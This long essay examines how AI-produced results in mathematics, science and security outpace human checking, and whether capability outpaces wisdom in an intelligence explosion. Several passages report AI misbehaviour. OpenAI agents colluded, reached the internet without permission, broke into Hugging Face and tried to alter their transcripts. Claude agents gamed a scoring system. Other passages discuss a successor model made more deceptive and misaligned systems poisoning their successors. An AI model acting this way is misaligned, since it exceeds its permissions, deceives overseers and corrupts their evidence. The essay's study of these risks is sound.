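On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI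 counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI caught the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

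Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, but it includes only the errors somebody has found. The way the error spread is more worrying, because when results arrive faster than anyone can check them, later results may already rely on a faulty one by the time somebody finds the fault.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

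Mathematical manuscripts are slow to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a machine-checked proof. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming.

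To save time, mathematicians normally judge a paper by its author and style. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Judging papers this way has served mathematicians well, but it is less useful when a badly written paper may contain a correct proof that experts have wanted for decades.

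### Checkers that keep up

The strongest reply is that checking can grow as fast as production. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

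In 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the startup Axiom's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of some 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of checked code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how individual mathematicians can verify their own papers with only a subscription to a leading AI model.

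The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with Claude's help and announced it on 20 November. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* in the Hindustan Times. Xataka reports that one version of the checker took only 28 minutes.

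Lean can check Claude's proofs independently because its core is a small program that applies fixed logical rules, which makes it a very different kind of software from Claude. Programmers have also written several versions of this core in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. For proofs, the machine-checkable share in the example could rise from 45% to nearly 100%, and the backlog of unchecked results could disappear.

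People would still have to check what the machine has proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean, though, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a similar mistake could produce a true statement that differs from the intended one.

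An expert would spot this slip at once, but other statements are much harder to check. Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Somebody would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the code states the right theorem, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have read the most difficult ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because its definition takes one line and was already in Lean's shared library.

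In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

A dispute over physics shows the same gap. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a famous prize problem. After the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the certified theorem establishes only a weak kind of existence that the problem's official description explicitly excludes. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether the theorem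 meets the problem's requirements.

### Certified without being understood

In September OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the computer-checked version, written in Lean code, doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who works through the paper to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be studying a different proof from the one the computer checked.

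Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics mainly for its consistency and reliability as a support for science. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that "knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding". They describe a company that used AI to finish another team's formal proof about packing spheres. The original team decided the company's code wasn't worth cleaning up, so it discarded the code and wrote its own, with plenty of help from AI.

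An intelligence explosion may not have to wait for people to understand new results, because an AI system can build on a certified theorem or a tested algorithm whether or not anyone understands it. But the people who decide what to do with the results need to understand them, at least well enough to foresee the consequences. Machine checking therefore removes a limit on capability that still applies to wisdom.

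AI can also help with understanding. When the Yang–Mills code came out, a committee of physicists was still withholding the 1,147-page document that explains the proof. Within hours, other groups had AI agents writing their own explanations. Avigad and colleagues praise two earlier AI results, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that added to understanding and were later used by other mathematicians. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results in its October release.

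How much this helps depends on how fast the number of results grows. Suppose an expert needs a month to absorb a well-explained result. The solutions to 372 problems would then take 31 years of expert time, which the world's mathematicians could easily spare between them. If the number of results doubled every year, those from the tenth year after that would take nearly 32,000 years of expert time. Better explanations might cut the month to a day, but about five more years of doubling would cancel that gain.

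### Results that need a laboratory

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

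Checking also uses up part of the time AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. The backlogs are self-reported, and a longer list of untested ideas could just mean that AI suggests many poor ones.

Still, this pattern is what one would expect, because a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question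 that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

AI reviewers could read far more papers than people can, and they would presumably catch many errors in statistics or reasoning. But unlike Lean, an AI reviewer doesn't apply a fixed set of rules, and if it resembles the model that wrote the paper, it may miss the same errors. It also can't tell whether a drug works just by reading papers.

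Human review is under strain. Nguyen (2026), in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, cites figures showing that editors at a group of microbiology journals now contact 6.8 potential reviewers per manuscript, up from 4.8. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, typically about 550 days after publication. In a field whose output doubles every year, output would nearly triple in that time, and many of the new papers could rely on a flawed paper before it was retracted.

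The worked example assumes that the capacity to check grows slowly, but in Nguyen's economic model it can also shrink. Reviewers learn to recognise original work partly by reading, so if AI fills the literature with material that only recombines existing knowledge, their judgment gets worse and they let more of it through. In the main simulation, the ability to judge research declines beyond recovery about nine years before research itself goes into lasting decline, and measured innovation still looks healthy during those years.

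The nine-year figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions. One is that AI helps more with recombining old ideas than with finding new ones, which seems less safe after a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The trap also disappears from the model if reading poor material doesn't harm reviewers' judgment. But the danger is real, because a field will look very productive when its researchers have stopped noticing their errors.

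Individual scientists can protect themselves somewhat by checking more carefully when more is at stake. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. They may have checked other answers outside the chat.

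### Flaws that wait for repairs

In computer security, the backlog forms at the last step, when flaws have to be repaired. An expert can often confirm a software flaw quickly by trying to exploit it. Repairing it takes longer, because the fix must not break anything else and every user has to install it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some flaws were probably too recent to have been repaired and a public list can lag behind the repairs. AI can also draft repairs, but maintainers still have to review them before using them.

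A security flaw can become more dangerous the longer it goes unrepaired, because attackers may also have AI that finds it, whereas a theorem usually does no harm while it goes unread. The speed at which an AI finds flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much safer it makes people.

### Keeping track of the AI systems themselves

People also have to check and understand the AI systems that produce these results. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them.

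Chan and colleagues expect automated AI research to make oversight even harder, because people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and will eventually have less of the expertise needed to recognise them. AI systems can also interfere with the evidence people use to check them, whereas a mathematical proof stays the same while someone reads it. In one incident that Chan and colleagues describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, the agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the transcripts of what they had done.

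Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated and to let independent auditors examine it. Two companies have begun admitting outsiders voluntarily. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

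OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These assessors can see unreleased models and internal records that outsiders can't learn about from the public products. But they depend on the companies for that access. Redactions can also keep other researchers from checking the assessors' conclusions, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment did.

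Delays also matter more as progress speeds up. At the growth rate METR measured, if a report comes out three months late, the newest models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the assessed models could.

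## Why capability might outpace wisdom at every stage

Outside assessors can report what a company's newest model can do, but someone still has to judge whether to build the next one. Several writers have argued that humanity's judgment lags behind its power and that the gap is growing.

### The wisdom race

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord (2020) took up this idea in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, several years before he worked on the mathematics of intelligence explosions. He argues that human power has grown exponentially, while wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He compares humanity to an adolescent who risks the rest of a long life while thinking only a few hours ahead. For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, people had no means of wiping themselves out, but nuclear weapons made this plausible in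 1945. Ord puts the chance that humanity would destroy itself at about 1% for the last century and one in six for this one.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same thought to AI, comparing people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb.

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016) describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that wisdom could safely lag for most of history because people learned from their mistakes. They invented fire and later the fire extinguisher, then cars and later seat belts. With nuclear weapons or very capable AI, people may not get a second chance. Tegmark adds that technology speeds up because people can often use one technology to build another that is twice as powerful.

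Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies speeding up AI development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warns that AI is about to give humanity "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody knows whether human institutions are mature enough to use it. He asks readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He believes AI has already begun to speed up its own development and may be only one or two years from building its successors without help. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

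### The argument in four premises

A gap between power and wisdom in 2026 doesn't have to persist through every stage of an intelligence explosion. The argument that it would persist has four premises:

1. Each gain in capability raises the stakes, because mistakes do more damage and are harder to undo.
2. Capability improves through quick, clear feedback, while feedback on wisdom is slow and noisy.
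3. Competition rewards capability more than it rewards wisdom.
4. Each gain in capability brings the next one sooner.

If all four are true, every stage requires more wisdom than the last, leaves less time to acquire it, and gives the people in charge little reward for trying.

Some technologies lower the stakes. Ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, for example, would make a pandemic less dangerous. The premise that each gain raises the stakes is more plausible for AI research, which produces general abilities that people can use for attack as well as defence.

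The premise about feedback has good support, some of it from sceptics. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop in which a better system produces better data, which improves the system further. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, while the cars needed more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing on public roads would have been too dangerous. Governments also can't run thousands of trials of an economic policy, and people may still disagree about whether a policy was wise long after its effects are known.

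Feedback about catastrophes is especially poor. About 80 years without a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a war that ended civilisation were one in six per century, the world would still get through 80 years about 86% of the time. A much longer record is more informative. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion, so the risk must be lower. No comparable record exists for a technology that is a few years old.

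Tegmark blames the problem of competition on a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, although everyone would be better off if all changed. His examples are overfishing and global warming. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this to AI. If countries can grow faster by taking risks with safety, reckless countries gain power and careful ones may lower their standards to keep up.

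The least certain premise is that each gain brings the next one sooner. It depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If r is below 1, wisdom could catch up even if it grows slowly.

### How much experience people can draw on

Good judgment depends heavily on precedent, and fast growth makes precedents scarce. A simple model of this scarcity treats the sum of all past activity as experience and divides it by the present level of activity. If activity grows at a continuous rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt). Experience up to time t is then proportional to e^(gt)/g, and the ratio settles at 1/g.

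At 5% growth a year, all past activity adds up to 20 years of activity at the present level, compared with only one year at 100% growth. In the faster-growing world, far more is happening that nobody has dealt with before, even though people haven't forgotten anything.

Experience also goes out of date. If it loses relevance at a rate d, the ratio becomes 1/(g + d). If d is 5% a year, the slow-growing world's 20 years of experience drop to 10, while the fast-growing world's one year drops only to about eleven months. Rapid change would probably also raise d, since advice about last year's AI systems may not apply to this year's.

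However fast the exponential growth, the ratio never falls to zero, so people always have some precedent to work from. That changes if we extend the model to singular growth, which it doesn't normally cover. Suppose activity has grown at 5% a year for a long time, so the ratio is 20 years. Activity then starts to grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), where T is 20 years after the change and t is the time since the change. The growth rate is still 5% at first, but the ratio is now:

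(T − t) · [1 + ln(T/(T − t))]

One year before T, activity is 20 times its starting level, and all past experience equals about four years of activity at that new level. Five weeks before T, it equals about seven months at the level reached by then. On the last day it equals ten days, and at T the ratio of past experience to current activity reaches zero.

A minimum generation time would stop this decline. In the earlier example, where each generation of chips took at least three months, computers eventually became sixteen times as fast every year. If activity grew at that rate, the ratio would settle at a little over four months.

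The model treats the whole world as one actor, which makes experience look scarcer than it is for most people. At 100% growth, a company that does a thousandth of the world's work can draw on experience worth a thousand years of its own activity, because it can learn from everybody else. An AI project that did half the world's work could draw on only two years' worth. So the leader of an intelligence explosion might have the fewest precedents to learn from.

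The ratio measures how much experience people can draw on, and only one part of wisdom depends on that. People can live through a great deal and learn little, and an AI system might learn more from one well-documented crisis than a government does from five.

### A century in a decade

To show how an acceleration would feel, Forethought imagines the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and an atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War takes about seven months. In late 1928 the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

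Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different course "filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would follow the same course in less time. The danger comes from speeding up technology while people think and hold elections at the usual pace. This would be like living through the century at its original speed but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

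Forethought considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI systems collectively match human researchers. It estimates that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Even in its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year. That leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and equipment shortages, though nobody knows how far extra thinking can make up for them.

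A "century of progress" is also an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science might advance by several centuries while medicine, which needs trials on people, advances by a few decades. If dangers come mainly from the fast fields and protection from the slow ones, protection will lag behind danger, and the average won't show it.

A mismatch can also arise within a single field. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and given to each person. Suppose AI cuts the design time for both to one day. An outbreak that doubles every week would still grow from one case to about a million in 20 weeks, while vaccination would be limited by how fast factories and nurses could work. The world would know what to do and want to do it, but wouldn't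 have enough time. It would have needed the wisdom to build spare factories or restrict access to the virus designs before the outbreak.

Chan and colleagues expect less of a mismatch in computer security, where attack and defence may both run at the speed of AI. But people can still be slow to install the defence, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws shows.

### When AI systems build their successors

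An AI system can be good enough at research to build a better successor without being able to judge whether it should, or what the successor will value. A system that surpassed people at everything would presumably surpass them at judgment too, but a system doesn't need to be that broadly capable to build its successor.

Suppose a model working on its successor finds a training method that makes the successor 20% better at research, which an afternoon of tests could confirm. Suppose the method also makes the successor slightly more willing to deceive people when it is unlikely to be caught. The tests may never produce that situation, so the model could approve the method on good evidence and still be wrong about how honest its successor is.

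Human developers have the same difficulty. Amodei describes training an AI system as closer to growing something than to building it. He warns that a fault that arises in training may stay hidden during testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances. An AI developer that used the same training methods would have this problem too. Even if it worked faster than a person at every step, it might still have no direct way to read its successor's values.

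In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the published version of his ICML keynote, Narayanan gives another reason to expect this. He says AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks without them. He therefore thinks self-improvement could soon make AI systems faster and more efficient, but he doubts it would make them more creative, because nobody knows how to test creativity properly. A good test of values would probably be at least as hard to write.

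A flaw could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. People would then have to find flaws in a new system even though the AI that built it had an incentive to hide them.

An AI system with lasting aims of its own would also have a reason to be cautious, because building a more capable successor with different aims would put its own at risk. If it understood the risk, it might refuse to continue until it had solved the problem, though this restraint would serve the system's aims and possibly nobody else's. A model that only carries out the tasks it receives would have no such reason to stop, and if one model refused, the company could give the work to another.

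The same questions arise at the next stage, when the successor has to judge a still more capable system. Its judgment may not have improved as much as its research skill. If companies choose each generation by its results on research tests, judgment will keep up only if it happens to improve with those results.

### Knowledge can bring wisdom

The argument may underestimate how much wisdom comes from knowledge. In 1983 Sagan and his colleagues studied the effects of nuclear war using simple climate models that had grown out of work on other planets. They found that soot from burning cities might rise above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. It could then block sunlight for a decade and cool the world by more than five degrees on average, enough to ruin harvests. The finding gave people a new reason for restraint, and, as Ord recounts, Sagan then asked in a foreign policy journal what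 it meant for governments that owned nuclear weapons.

The discovery of nuclear winter counts against the premise that feedback on wisdom is always slow, because nobody had to fight a nuclear war to learn what the soot would do. The discovery still came 38 years after the first bomb, when the world's arsenals were near their peak. But AI could speed up climate modelling as well as weapons research, so a similar warning might come sooner.

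AI could help with forecasting too, where every prediction eventually turns out right or wrong. Forethought thinks AI systems could outperform the best human forecasters and earn trust through their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they think chance already limits accuracy there. Even if they are right, AI could make forecasts of that quality much faster and cheaper.

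More capable societies can also become more careful. Forethought cites evidence that as countries get richer, they spend more on safety and become less likely to go to war. In the 20th century, people developed nuclear weapons, but the idea of universal human rights also spread and modern environmentalism emerged, though so did fascism.

So foresight may keep up with capability wherever calculation or quick forecasts can supply it. The objection is weaker for aims, because a climate model can show what a war would do to harvests but not what is worth fighting for. It is also weaker for restraint. Officials already have access to impartial experts, yet Forethought notes that they often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. A government could likewise ignore a superhuman adviser if it disliked the recommendations.

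### Societies have restrained dangerous competition

The history of industrial safety counts against the premise that competition always rewards capability over wisdom. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. They could do this because much of the cost of accidents fell on workers and customers, who had trouble judging the risks beforehand. Companies stopped competing this way when regulation made them bear the cost.

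The more careful company sometimes wins. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the self-driving car industry. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after regulators took away its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was part of the reason for these outcomes, though a handful of companies is weak evidence.

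These cases show that competition can reward wisdom when somebody sets the rules. The companies all answered to governments that could fine them or close them down, but rival states have no such authority above them. According to Forethought, the major countries would probably all prefer a world without biological weapons, but find it very hard to verify and enforce an agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret systems and works differently. That is reasonable for an essay on the economy, but it excludes the kind of competition in which restraint is hardest.

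The industrial cases also fit Tegmark's account of learning from mistakes. Steamboats exploded and mines collapsed, and people wrote better rules afterward. Learning this way works only if a society survives its early accidents and has time to learn from them before the technology changes again.

### Slow adoption may leave time to adjust

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI changes the world only when people use it, and that people take decades to reorganise work around a powerful technology. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after engineers redesigned whole factories around the production line and managers changed how they hired and trained workers.

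On this view, a laboratory breakthrough doesn't raise the stakes straight away, and faster breakthroughs don't bring equally fast effects. The objection therefore applies to the premises about both stakes and speed. The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the objection to AI systems that improve themselves. Many limits on AI come from regulations, habits and institutions, so better technical design can't remove them. For example, Narayanan pointed out in his keynote that a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly a computer designs it.

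He also gave evidence that companies have good reason to adopt AI slowly. His team tested leading models released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and detecting their own mistakes, rose by only five to ten percentage points. A company that can't predict when an AI agent will fail has to keep people watching it, and those people can also notice harm.

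Slow adoption is a strong objection to any forecast that AI will transform hospitals or law courts within months. It is a weaker objection to FOOM, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so the harm didn't depend on any customer adopting them. An AI company can also use a new model to build the next one long before most other businesses have reorganised around the old one.

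Slow adoption also delays protection. If a hospital takes ten years to install a new system for detecting epidemics, it goes without that protection in the meantime, even if an epidemic comes from a laboratory. Someone who wants to release a virus doesn't need to reorganise an industry first. Slow adoption therefore leaves time to adjust only if the dangerous uses are slow as well.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that gradual effects don't make AI the same kind of thing as electricity, because a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it. Narayanan's position has since become more conditional. The follow-up essay applied the argument even to self-improving AI, but in his 2026 keynote he said the framework holds unless self-improvement or something similar causes a sharp break with the past. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very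 worried about it.

### Every stage or only some

The objections raise too many exceptions to the claim that capability outpaces wisdom at every stage. Regulation has ended races between companies, and science has sometimes warned people in time. Even if all four premises were true, they would not imply that wisdom falls behind at every stage.

Suppose society needs three years to learn to handle each new level of AI. The first level lasts eight years before the next arrives, the second lasts four, the third two and the fourth one. Society has five years to spare at the first level and one at the second. At the third it falls a year behind, and by the end of the fourth it is three years behind. Anyone who looked only at the first two levels would see wisdom keeping up with capability and might reasonably expect that to continue.

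Capability is much more likely to outpace wisdom at some stages than at every stage. This would probably happen late in an intelligence explosion, when each stage is short. The risk is also greater where rivals answer to no common authority, or where harm can spread without anyone deciding to adopt a new technology.

Even this weaker claim is serious if some mistakes are permanent. If humanity had a 95% chance of handling each of ten independent stages well, it would have only about a 60% chance of handling all ten well.

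In practice, the stages would affect one another. Handling an early stage well could produce institutions that make later ones safer. But Forethought points out that a small group might seize power with only moderately capable AI, before anyone built a system wise enough to advise against it. That group could then control the more capable systems that came later, including those that might have given better advice.

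## Whether wisdom can be sped up or capability slowed down

If a society needs three years to learn to handle each new level of AI, it will fall behind when a level lasts only two years, and further behind when the next lasts only one. Halving its learning time to eighteen months would let it keep up at the two-year level, but it would still fall behind at the one-year level. To keep up for longer, it would have to keep getting faster at learning, or slow AI down so that each level lasts longer.

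### Choosing which knowledge comes first

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, proposed differential intellectual progress, which means giving priority to knowledge that reduces risk over knowledge that increases it. For AI, this means that work on safety, including its philosophical side, should advance faster than work on capability. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applied the idea more widely in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He thought social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation should generally come before faster technology.

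Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts they could have become as good as several more centuries of experience made them. On this view, the important thing is how wise a society is when it reaches a given technology, and a society that gets there faster may be less wise when it arrives.

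It is often hard to tell which knowledge belongs in which group. Tomasik admits that education speeds up technology as well as wisdom, and that better forecasting might fuel an arms race if militaries used it. AI companies face the same difficulty. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with broader progress in AI. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which was also key to building the first AI assistants. A company that tries to fund only safety research may therefore gain some capability as well.

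### A wisdom explosion

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong suggests that AI companies may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion. He thinks they should instead aim for a loop in which wisdom produces more wisdom. He defines "wisdom" only loosely, and he expects the loop to involve people and AI systems working together, preferably across several organisations, rather than a single machine.

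Leong thinks wisdom could compound because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question. A minister who chooses advisers well, for example, gets better advice, including about whom to appoint next. The loop can also run the other way, since a minister who appoints flatterers will be told they were good choices. Leong accepts that people need some wisdom to start with, but he thinks it may be enough that they aren't too ideological to escape a bad pattern of thought.

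This is a plausible account of how wisdom feeds back on itself, but it leaves open how strongly. The returns might diminish, as they do for the machines in Chalmers's example. Researchers can estimate r for AI software from past data, but nobody has comparable data for wisdom.

Leong also expects careless people to gain less from a wisdom explosion than from an intelligence explosion. They are less likely to want one, especially if it means giving up some capability. Since people are part of the loop, foolish operators would feed it poor judgment and get poor judgment back. If they got a wise system anyway, they might not know what to ask it, or they might ignore its answers. It might also make them see their own foolishness. Because the wisest people aren't all exceptionally clever, Leong thinks fairly weak models might be enough for a wisdom explosion, and using them would add less to the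 race for capability.

Whether this works depends on which part of wisdom is involved. Good judgment about aims is little use to someone already committed to a bad one, but foresight and restraint would help a patient dictator as much as a cautious company. Leong's broad definition of wisdom includes wise strategy, so a system that met it could be quite useful to people with bad aims. A careless company could also ignore wise advice and keep racing. Leong hopes that responsible groups could use their wiser systems to persuade such companies honestly and without manipulation, though this would work only if the companies listened.

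### AI systems that do safety research

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) puts metacognition at the centre of wise AI. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example noticing that one doesn't know enough to answer a question. Researchers can test some of this. If a system says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, they can check whether about eighty are right.

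A team at Anthropic has tested whether AI can speed up safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that nine Claude agents far outdid two human researchers at training a strong model under a weak supervisor, a problem people will face on a larger scale with superhuman AI. The supervisor was a language model with half a billion parameters. The strong model had four billion and had to learn which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

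The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the student to 75% would close three-quarters of the gap. By this measure the agents reached 97%, compared with the researchers' 23%.

Each agent worked separately and shared its findings on a forum. The agents improved faster when the researchers gave each one a different rough direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own answers.

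Not all of the methods transferred. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, it raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

The agents also cheated. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they found the correct ones by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right and used that instead of learning from the supervisor. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. The researchers could recognise the cheating because they knew what an honest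 solution would look like, but an agent that had found a way to seem wise would be much harder to catch.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten common failures, including deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. Claude agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving them. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. One of these failures was answering confidently when the model should have signalled doubt, so AI agents have already improved one small piece of metacognition.

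Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic adds that the tests only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They may not, because, as Pachocki warns, a model with well-behaved reasoning can learn to bend that reasoning when further training rewards it for reaching very hard objectives.

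### Training without an answer key

These experiments worked because a computer could score each attempt, but a computer mostly can't score wisdom. Leong replies that developers could still train wisdom on problems with known solutions or in simulators, if they took more care. For example, an AI system might advise an imaginary government through hundreds of simulated crises, which could well improve its foresight. But someone would have to write the scoring rule, and if the rule rewarded avoiding war above all else, the system would learn to surrender.

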